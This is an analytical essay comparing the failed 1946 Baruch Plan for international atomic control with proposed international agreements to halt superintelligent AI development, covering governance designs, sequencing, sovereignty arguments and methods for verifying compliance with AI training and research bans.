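Rival governments would have less reason to fear each other's use of a technology if neither controlled it. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed handing its atomic plants, and eventually its knowledge of how to make the bombs, to an international authority. The talks had failed by the end of the year. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should give something up first and who should make the final decisions. A treaty on AI would have to settle both questions.

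### Owning the dangerous work

The proposal began in January 1946, when the State Department asked five consultants to study the control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its only physicist. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which they offered as "a place to begin". It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, because Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee that received it.

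The five consultants first considered inspection. Countries would promise not to make bombs, run their own atomic industries and admit foreign inspectors. The consultants unanimously decided that inspection alone could not provide security. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what a government intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. The consultants also doubted that able people would want the job, which they compared to enforcing Prohibition.

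The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers and small research reactors, and run some power reactors under licence.

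International ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what its owners plan to do with the ore, as they would if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". They also thought the Authority had to be a leader in research, because an agency that only policed other people's work would soon know less than the people it was policing.

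The Authority would not be able to defend its plants against the countries where they stood, so the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world. If one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. This unusual kind of disarmament would leave several countries about equally close to having a bomb.

All of this depended on nobody being able to make an atomic bomb without uranium. Barnard and colleagues conceded that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but the number needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a similar authority for AI might eventually have to control hardware that is nearly everywhere.

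### Baruch adds punishment

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve countries. In his speech of 14 June 1946, known as *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme but allowed the Authority to manage some dangerous activities without owning them.

Baruch also added penalties, which the consultants had deliberately not addressed, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme. He wanted governments to agree in advance on swift punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

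Baruch argued against the veto because there would be no time for a long debate. He estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing. Once the Authority had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Every country that received a plant would therefore have needed less time to build a bomb under the plan, which made a quick response more important.

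Removing the veto probably would not have made punishment much more certain. The main obstacle to punishing the Soviet Union was its army, and countries that voted to punish it would still have had to decide whether to fight. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the demand for swift and sure punishment was almost certain to prevent the Soviets from accepting the plan. The consultants had asked only for a warning early enough for other countries to respond, alone or together.

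The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) puts the condition more bluntly, saying that the United States would give up its stockpile once no other state could build a bomb.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), an official Soviet collection, contains the text. Governments would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would have six months to pass laws against violations. The draft provided for no inspectors, and Gromyko said the veto should remain "in any circumstances", according to the N.Z.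 Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

The three-month deadline would have affected only the United States, which had about nine bombs at the time. The draft would not have closed the plants that made bomb material, so the Americans could have built more bombs. But they would have had no reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Gromyko defended national sovereignty throughout the talks, but his draft treaty let the great powers, and not small countries, refuse to be bound. It could take effect only if all five permanent members of the Security Council ratified it. It would then bind every state in the world, including those that had never joined.

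The Soviet position on inspection changed during the autumn. At the end of July, Gromyko was still arguing that no inspection could guarantee peace, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. In October, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. The next month, Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies.

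In June 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed a detailed scheme. An International Control Commission would periodically inspect mines and atomic plants, and could make special visits if it suspected a violation. This went well beyond the first Soviet draft, but it left the plants under national control, an arrangement the American consultants had rejected. The commission could also only recommend penalties to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

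### Who would have to go first

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs. They disagreed about which steps should come first, because any order would leave one side exposed if the other backed out.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet draft of June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and brings it under control | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
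| Later steps | The Authority takes over dangerous plants, and the United States shares its knowledge in stages | Governments pass laws to punish violators |
| Last step | The United States gives up its bombs | None; the 1947 proposals add inspection |
| If the plan collapses halfway | The United States still has bombs, plants and expertise | The United States has plants and expertise but no bombs, and nobody has checked the Soviet Union |

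Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign geologists, hand over its uranium, and stop work on a bomb while the United States kept its own. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had presented this to the American government as an advantage, because the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down during the transition. The report was public, so Soviet officials could read this too.

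The loss of time might have mattered more to Stalin than the American bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. If it had stopped work in August 1946 to comply with the plan, and the plan had collapsed three years later, it would still have been about three years from a bomb instead of having one. American scientists would have lost nothing comparable, because they would still have known how to build the weapon.

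Sharing the knowledge would have corrected some of this imbalance, but the United States intended to share it gradually and explain how to build the bomb only at the end. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten another country's five-year programme by as much as a year. They would probably have saved Stalin less time, because his spies had already obtained a great deal of information about the bomb's design.

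The Americans also had a reasonable objection to going first. They were rapidly bringing their soldiers home from Europe while large Soviet forces remained there. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, this is why the United States refused to give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. It was also offering to end a monopoly it could have kept for a few more years. In 1944, two of its leading scientific officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years.

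In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban on atomic bombs and the international controls begin at the same time. This would have left the United States with more of the risk, because a government can take apart nine bombs in a few weeks, whereas an authority would need years to survey the Soviet Union for uranium. The two sides could have divided the risk more evenly by agreeing to retire a few bombs each time the authority took over more of the world's mines, but no such schedule could have removed the American advantage in knowledge.

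### The vote, and whether agreement was possible

On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, according to the newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, although debate continued into 1948.

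The ten-to-nothing vote helps to explain why Moscow distrusted an authority without a veto. A Soviet official who saw it could reasonably expect to lose the important votes in the Authority too. Potyarkin and Kortunov claim that the plan would have put Soviet atomic production under American control and let the United States gather military intelligence, but their book is propaganda and blames the West for nearly every failed disarmament proposal since 1922.

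Western governments considered Soviet sovereignty the obstacle. An October 1949 report on the negotiations concluded that most of the powers put world security above sovereignty, while the Soviet Union put its sovereignty first, according to a chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The majority could say this more easily because they did not expect the Authority to act against them.

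Historians disagree about how much the American terms mattered. David Holloway, who has studied the Soviet bomb programme and Stalin's papers, doubts that Stalin wanted an agreement. He points out in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. On this account, the Soviet proposals were meant to stop the United States from gaining politically from its nuclear monopoly. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

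In a 1974 article, Barton Bernstein was more critical of the United States. He concluded that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. If he is right, blaming only Soviet secrecy is too simple, because Washington also chose terms that protected its own position.

The evidence from Stalin's papers makes Holloway's view more likely. Stalin approved inspection only after an adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak, and the bomb programme never slowed. Still, Gromyko was recalling the decision decades later, and he gave a second reason for it, that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Nobody can know how Stalin would have answered an offer that required the United States to disarm early, because Washington never made one.

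### MIRI's Executive Council

The international authority in MIRI's draft treaty would be less ambitious than Baruch's. Governments and companies would keep their data centres and chips, and the authority would monitor how they used the chips.

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and monitoring. The two countries would lead a defensive coalition whose members would stop their own work towards superintelligence and prevent non-members from building it. The council could later admit other states that are powerful or have particular leverage over AI.

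This arrangement avoids the Soviet Union's problem in 1946, because with only two members, neither can outvote the other. MIRI's proposals would allow exemptions from the training limit by a two-thirds vote of the council, which in a council of two requires both votes. With a third member, two votes would be enough, and China or the United States could be outvoted. Both would probably demand a permanent veto before admitting anyone else.

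But a mutual veto would bring back the problem Baruch wanted to remove. If the United States accused China of secretly training a prohibited model, China could block any joint finding against itself. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by supporting independent American and Chinese efforts to check compliance, so neither government has to rely on the council for information.

Smaller countries would have much less influence. They would have to accept limits on large training runs and AI research, as well as American and Chinese intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues want amendments to require the agreement of only a few parties, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. They would also allow the training thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect. A country could therefore join under one limit and later be bound by a stricter one it had no vote on. In return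 for joining, it might receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

France, Russia and the United Kingdom would lose status, because each has a veto in the Security Council but would initially have no seat on the Executive Council. Taiwan would pose a more awkward problem. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, which gives it the kind of leverage that Scher and colleagues mention, but China claims the island as its territory and would be very unlikely to accept it as an equal member.

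A council of two is undemocratic but probably realistic. Few other countries could build a superintelligence soon, and a larger council would take longer to act. Countries that cannot build a superintelligence would give up little by promising not to. A country such as France, which has its own AI companies and might hope to catch up, would give up more.

### Would a halt on AI also leave one side ahead?

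MIRI's plan is easier to sequence than the Baruch Plan. No country has a superintelligence to destroy yet, so the United States and China could stop training on the same day. Scher and colleagues also describe a version that builds up to the full agreement in stages, which would let each government see some compliance before taking larger risks.

The countries would not be equal if the agreement collapsed, however. Suppose that one has a million H100 chips in monitored data centres and the other has 100,000, and that both return to training at half speed. These numbers are hypothetical. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take the first country:

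10^27 FLOP ÷ (10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.5) = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days

The second country's breakout would take ten times as long, or nearly eight months, even though both countries had obeyed the same rule. The country with more chips would probably also have better models and more unpublished research to start from. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their proposal, but a country with that many more chips would keep much of its lead.

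In 1946 the consultants proposed balancing dangerous plants between countries. An AI treaty could do something similar by moving chips or allowing China to build more until breakout times were closer. This would make the agreement fairer, but it would also give the United States less time to respond if China broke it. Both sides could instead destroy or disable chips until they had equal numbers, but the United States would then make most of the sacrifice, as it would have under Gromyko's draft.

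### An international monopoly on AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss an international monopoly, a design much closer to the original American plan. Governments would place the most advanced AI under a single organisation, and nobody else would be allowed to work at the frontier. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not recommend this design over every alternative, and think it is too early to tell which kind of international control is most feasible.

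Proponents of an international monopoly on AI development expect it to need less invasive monitoring than a system in which many countries develop AI under agreed limits, though it might erode national sovereignty. Any large training run outside the organisation would be a violation, just as any uranium mine outside an international mining monopoly would be, so inspectors would not have to decide whether the run is safe or what it is for.

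MIRI's ban shares this advantage, since any new training run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal whatever its purpose. A monopoly would add the other thing the consultants wanted, an authority that does research and so understands how others might cheat. It would also have benefits to distribute, such as new medicines, which could persuade countries to join. A body that only enforces a halt would do no research and have no such benefits to offer, and after twenty years its inspectors might know very little about new ways of building AI.

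An international organisation that took over AI development would be building the technology that a halt is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues reject a joint global project for this reason. They write that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make very advanced AI follow human values. If a superintelligence would escape human control, it would do so whether a company or the United Nations built it. An international monopoly would remove the pressure to race, which should leave more time for safety work, but its members would still have to agree on when to stop.

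A monopoly on AI would also be harder to protect than one on atomic energy. Baruch estimated that a government that seized an atomic plant would need up to a year to make a bomb. Someone who copied the weights of the organisation's best model could start using it almost immediately. Placing copies in several countries would preserve a balance between them, but it would give thieves more places to steal from.

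| Design | Who decides | Who can block | What smaller states give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's Authority | An international body, with voting rules still to be negotiated | No single great power, when the issue is punishment | Control of uranium and dangerous atomic plants |
| Soviet control commission, 1947 | The Security Council, on the commission's advice | Any permanent member | The right to atomic weapons, and privacy for their plants |
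| MIRI's Executive Council | The United States and China at first | Either of them at first | Large training runs, some AI research and much of their say over later rules |
| International monopoly on AI | Whoever controls the organisation | Depends on its charter | The right to develop frontier AI themselves |

Governments would have to agree on the charter of a monopoly before they knew how powerful its AI would become. Whoever directed the organisation might gain more power than any present government has. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the alternative could be a single country with the same control. They see no reason to expect whoever first develops transformative AI to show the same restraint as the United States, which did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. For a small country, a vote in an international organisation would be better than no vote, provided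 the rules still constrained the organisation once it had such a powerful technology.

### Whether a ban protects sovereignty

Under all these designs, governments would give up some freedom of action. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that countries would lose far more without a ban. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 article for the defence think tank RUSI, he writes that a superintelligence nobody could control "would strip all states of their sovereignty". Every government should therefore, in principle, be able to accept a ban. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries to ban it globally.

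Browne uses "sovereignty" to mean a government's practical ability to run its country. A superintelligence would not alter any state's legal standing, but that standing would matter little if the government could no longer make its own decisions. A treaty, by contrast, limits what a government may lawfully do, with its consent, to protect its power to decide everything else. Baruch took a similar view in 1946, when he dismissed "narrow sovereignty" as a new name for isolation.

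The argument is convincing if Browne is right that nobody could control a superintelligence. In support, he cites scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and compares AI with the first atomic test. Before that test, physicists calculated that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but no comparable calculation exists for superintelligence. This is a good reason for caution, but the lack of a method of control today does not prove that a government with a large research programme will fail to find one.

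A government that expects to control a superintelligence it builds might see it as the best protection its sovereignty could have, which a ban would take away. Browne's argument cannot persuade such a government unless the government first comes to doubt that it could control a superintelligence.

It might still be persuaded by the risk of losing the race. Suppose a government believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, but only a 70% chance of building one before its rival. If it loses its independence in every other case, its chance of keeping it by racing is:

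0.7 × 0.9 = 63%

A government would protect its sovereignty better through a ban than by racing if the ban had more than a 63% chance of holding. If the government were certain of winning the race, the ban would need a better than 90% chance. A government confident of both winning and keeping control would therefore accept only a very reliable ban. These figures leave out the wealth that a successful project might bring and assume that a failed ban would be as bad as a lost race.

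Most countries have no realistic chance of building a superintelligence first. They would lose their independence to an uncontrolled one, and might lose much of it to an obedient one that belonged to the United States or China. Browne's conclusion holds for them even if his premise about control is wrong. Britain is probably one of these countries, so a British ban is easier to justify on grounds of sovereignty than an American or Chinese one.

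## Checking that a rival has really stopped

A government will not keep to a ban for long if it suspects that its rival is cheating, so a ban needs verification, a way for each side to check on the other. Great powers have let inspectors into missile bases and chemical plants, but only where the inspectors could do their job without learning too many other secrets. Inspectors checking for AI development would also have to work quickly, because a secret training run might take only a few weeks.

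### How much an inspector may learn

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more from using the information than from keeping the agreement. Rivals can agree only if some level of inspection meets both conditions.

In the earlier example, a rival had to catch at least 22% of cheating if the weapon had a good substitute, and at least 89% if it had none. Suppose that inspections thorough enough to catch more than 70% would also show the rival how to win a war. Inspections that catch between 22% and 70% of cheating would then be enough for the replaceable weapon. No level of inspection would work for the irreplaceable one, so both governments would keep arming even though an agreement would save them money.

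The upper limit depends on what each government could get by breaking the agreement. Suppose the two can share benefits worth 100. If the inspected government could get 45 by expelling the inspectors and building the weapon, the agreement must give it at least 45, leaving at most 55 for its rival. If the inspectors' discoveries make an attack worth 60 to the rival, no division of the benefits will satisfy both.

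In the model, rivals could always reach an agreement if inspectors could learn whether a government was complying and nothing else, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection would expose cheating at once, so the other side would be no worse off than in an open arms race, and until someone cheated, both would save the cost of arming. The obstacle to agreement in the model is that inspectors might also learn other secrets.

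The number of secrets at risk depends on what the agreement restricts. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making bomb-grade nuclear material with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Making the material is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Building a bomb is quick, small-scale work that looks much like testing ordinary explosives and could happen at any of dozens of military bases, so inspectors would need access to far more places. Large AI training runs are more like making the material, while AI research is more like building the bomb.

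### The evidence from Iraq and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for keeping him alive. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

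Most senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman go too far when they conclude that Iraq would otherwise have accepted full inspections and that there would have been no war in 2003. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into palaces, and the United States still invaded four months later. But the case shows that a government with no forbidden weapons may still have good reason to keep inspectors out. If China or the United States refused an inspection of a data centre, the refusal would not prove that it was cheating.

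Cold War arms talks show the value of being able to check on a rival from outside its territory. Talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks produced an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit improvements in satellite surveillance, which by then let each side check the other's missile silos reliably. Those improvements were probably necessary, but the Soviet Union had also caught up in long-range missiles by 1972. In 1964 it was far behind, and a freeze would have kept it there.

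### What inspectors would find in a data centre

Data centres contain some of the secrets that governments would most want to protect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a government's AI code and model weights might one day be as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that military software can lose its value when a rival sees it. Inspectors can count artillery shells without making them less effective, but if they see a hacking tool, their government can fix the flaw it exploits.

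Negotiators could try to exempt the most secret sites. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this as a sensible compromise, since Iran would have feared that visits to the bases would help American planners choose targets. A similar exemption would work less well for AI, because an intelligence agency's data centre can train a forbidden model as well as a commercial data centre can.

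Inspectors need to see less when a rule is simple. Coe and Vaynman suggest that between the world wars, the great powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but this would have harmed their economies too much. MIRI's ceiling on training makes inspection easier but has a similar drawback, because companies have to give up many harmless models.

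Coe and Vaynman also propose a neutral inspector who reports only whether each side is complying. The inspected government would have to believe that its rival had no spies on the inspector's staff, which Iraq had good reason to doubt. The United States and China also differ in openness. A free press covers American companies, so China can learn more about American data centres without inspections than the United States can learn about Chinese ones. During the Cold War, a similar imbalance led Washington to press for inspections and Moscow to resist them.

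### Catching a violation in time

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that governments must be able to detect a forbidden project early enough to stop it before it changes the balance of power. It follows that:

time to detect + time to stop < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a government that breaks the agreement needs to obtain the forbidden capability. Suppose that a country has hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined power of 10,000 H100s, and runs them at half speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's ceiling, would take:

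10^25 FLOP ÷ (10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.5) = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days

If other governments needed ten days to stop the run, they would have to discover it within 13 days. To have a 90% chance of doing so, inspectors and spies would need about a 16% chance of discovering it each day. A closely related draft treaty would have countries update their chip registers every 90 days, so a country that started cheating just after an update could finish three such runs before the next update.

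| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 4 months |

Building a superintelligence would take longer than the 23 days. With today's methods, 10^25 FLOP would produce a model well behind the current frontier, and the country would also need time for experiments and post-training. But if methods kept improving threefold a year, then in about three and a half years the same amount of computation could produce a model that matches Grok 4.

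Governments would have much longer to respond if they noticed the chips before the training began, because collecting 10,000 chips and preparing a building for them takes months. Scher and Thiergart think verification and enforcement should make a forbidden training run take at least a hundred times as long. In this example, that would mean leaving the cheat with only 100 hidden chips, which would need more than six years to finish the run.

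### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each new chip there and follow it to its destination. They could also track the machines that chip factories need, which would probably prevent anyone from building a secret factory for several years. Chips already in use are harder to track because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central register.

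On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, check serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody added or removed chips. American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of missile factories in much the same way.

Chips could also report their own location, so inspectors would not have to visit as often. A chip would answer signals from servers in several countries, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal gets there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. If a government extracted the key, it could have another device answer in the chip's place while the real chip worked somewhere else.

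The table combines Scher and Thiergart's assessments of the main methods. They estimated the waiting times in November 2024, assuming strong government support for the work.

| Method | What it can show | Estimated wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records and a chip register | How many chips exist and who should have them | Under a year | Companies sold millions of chips before records began |
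| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Under two years | They cover only declared sites |
| Satellites | Where large data centres are | Under a year | They miss small sites and cannot see inside |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Two to four years | A government might extract the secret key |
| Secure processors beside chips | What the chips are doing | Two to three years | Each side may fear that the other has built in a hidden flaw |
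| Limits on connections between chips | That small groups of chips cannot join in a large training run | Short, with existing technology | They interfere with some lawful uses |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether a secret project exists | Short, with many precedents | Somebody has to talk |

### What outsiders can learn about Horinger

Analysts can estimate a data centre's power capacity without the owner's help. Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite images of a large data centre near Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, owned by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings for their Epoch AI study, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power they can use.

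One part of the campus had so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye ruled out powerful AI chips there. Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a tower and the blur of turning fans suggested that buildings were in use, and Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four were running.

The images could not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. That made Horinger about 7% as powerful as the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a directory entry updated on 27 November, gives the American site 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which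 would make Horinger about 5.5% as powerful.

This is precise enough for a general comparison between the two countries, but a treaty inspector would need much better figures. The low and high estimates for this one site differ by 105,000 H100-equivalents, more than ten times the size of the hidden cluster in the example above. Cottier and Bye also had information that a secret project would not provide, including Huawei's own documents and a public disclosure about one of the buildings.

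A hidden cluster would be hard to detect from its power use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the chips now running at Horinger use 170 megawatts. At the same efficiency, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 megawatts, which a large factory might use. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, over a thousand times what such a cluster would need. They also report that published estimates of the total differ by a factor of 15, though their company sells such data and has an interest in making other estimates look poor.

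Supply-chain records would have to be very accurate too. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. The hidden cluster would need about 13,000 of them, so losing track of 1.5% of the chips would be enough to hide it.

Satellites also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions with an old one. A rival would want to know which, because at half speed the chips at Horinger could perform 10^25 FLOP in three days and repeat Grok 4's training in under five months.

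### Checking what the chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart's most practical suggestion is to limit the connections between chips. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but the links between groups would be slow. Text answers are small enough to pass through a slow link, whereas chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, so the owner would reveal very little.

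These limits would not enforce MIRI's ceiling on their own. A group of 128 H100s running at half speed could perform 10^24 FLOP by itself in about six months, though it would need five years to reach 10^25. Slow links would also interfere with lawful models that produce images or video, and engineers may find ways to train across them.

The owner could also keep a record of every job its chips perform. Inspectors would pick some of the jobs at random and repeat them in a data centre that both governments trust, to check that the chips had done what the owner claimed. If a tenth of the entries were false, repeating 22 randomly chosen jobs would give a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry. But the owner would have to hand over its code, and rival governments may never agree on which data centre to trust.

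A secure processor beside each chip might avoid this problem. It would monitor the chip's work and report only whether the work was lawful, and the case around them would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. This comes close to the perfectly discreet inspector in Coe and Vaynman's model. However, each government would want to examine the design closely to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in it, and that examination could also reveal how to defeat the device.

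Tools for checking how chips are used appear to have progressed slowly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still lists them among the methods that need significant development. If governments agreed on a halt soon, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and spies.

### Why research is harder to check

A ban on research is much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because researchers need little equipment. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s running at half speed could do that much computation in three days, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep twice as many chips without monitoring. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

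Testing whether an idea works in large models takes many more chips, so inspectors have a better chance of detecting the work. Scher therefore recommends reviewing the code for training runs at monitored data centres to see whether it contains unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still invent a better method, but it could not use that method on the largest clusters without risking detection.

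Scher describes 28 ways to enforce restrictions on research. Inspectors could have offices at companies known to employ AI experts, as American nuclear regulators have had at power stations since 1978. AI tools could search a company's code for forbidden work and pass on only the suspicious parts, which would protect its other secrets. Inspectors could also test new models, since an unexplained improvement might mean that somebody had continued the research. These methods all depend on knowing which organisations to watch.

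Interviews, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers are the best ways to find unknown projects, and governments could use all three immediately. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers rewards and their families asylum. The American financial regulator already pays people who report fraud between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Whistleblowers are most likely to expose a large project. Suppose that a secret programme employs 500 people and that each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is:

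1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

However, it is only about 27% over the 23 days of the training run in the earlier example. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and still stayed largely hidden for years. Iraq concealed most of its biological programme after the Gulf War until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

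MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes this kind of monitoring more plausible. The number depends on whom officials count. The leading AI companies employ thousands of technical staff, while the world's software engineers and the employees of AI chip companies number in the tens of millions. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure and guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Intelligence agencies could keep track of tens of thousands of people, though doing so would considerably reduce their privacy.

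### When AI does the research

The estimate will matter much less once AI systems can do most of the research. A government would then need only a few trusted people to run a secret project. With ten staff instead of 500, the chance that somebody reports it within a year falls from 99.3% to less than 10%. Agencies that watched every known expert might also see nothing unusual. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect.

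AIs that do research are easier to monitor than human researchers in one respect. Officials can record everything a model reads and writes, and few people would object to this as strongly as they would to similar surveillance of scientists. AI companies already scan users' requests for forbidden uses and could fairly easily add AI research to the list. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the scans covered every chip, or that nobody had disguised research as ordinary programming.

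Governments could also try to keep capable models from existing or spreading. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and requiring the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. But testers cannot yet establish everything a model can do, and a rule for new models would not affect those already in use. Chips could be built to run only models on an approved list. Film and software companies have tried similar locks to prevent copying, with poor results.

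A secret project needs both experts and chips for now, so investigators can look for either. Once AI can do most of the research, the project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher doubts that AI companies could stop a well-equipped government from stealing the model, and thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem in verifying a research ban.

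## Countries that refuse, withdraw or cheat

A government can escape a ban by refusing to join it, by joining and later leaving, or by staying in and secretly breaking the rules. Only cheating breaks a promise, but any of the three could lead to a superintelligence. Governments have faced all three with nuclear weapons, and have tried remedies ranging from trade restrictions to bombing.

### Refusing to join

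The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to make, own or use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. It received the votes of 122 countries at the United Nations in 2017 and took effect in 2021. The disarmament campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, counts 75 parties and 25 more countries that have signed, together more than half the states in the world. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them.

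The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. In their declaration, members attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all countries outside the treaty to join, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a mechanism for helping victims of nuclear weapons, but not on how to fund it in the long run. No nuclear-armed state has joined yet, but Kawasaki adds that members have been discussing how to verify disarmament if one does.

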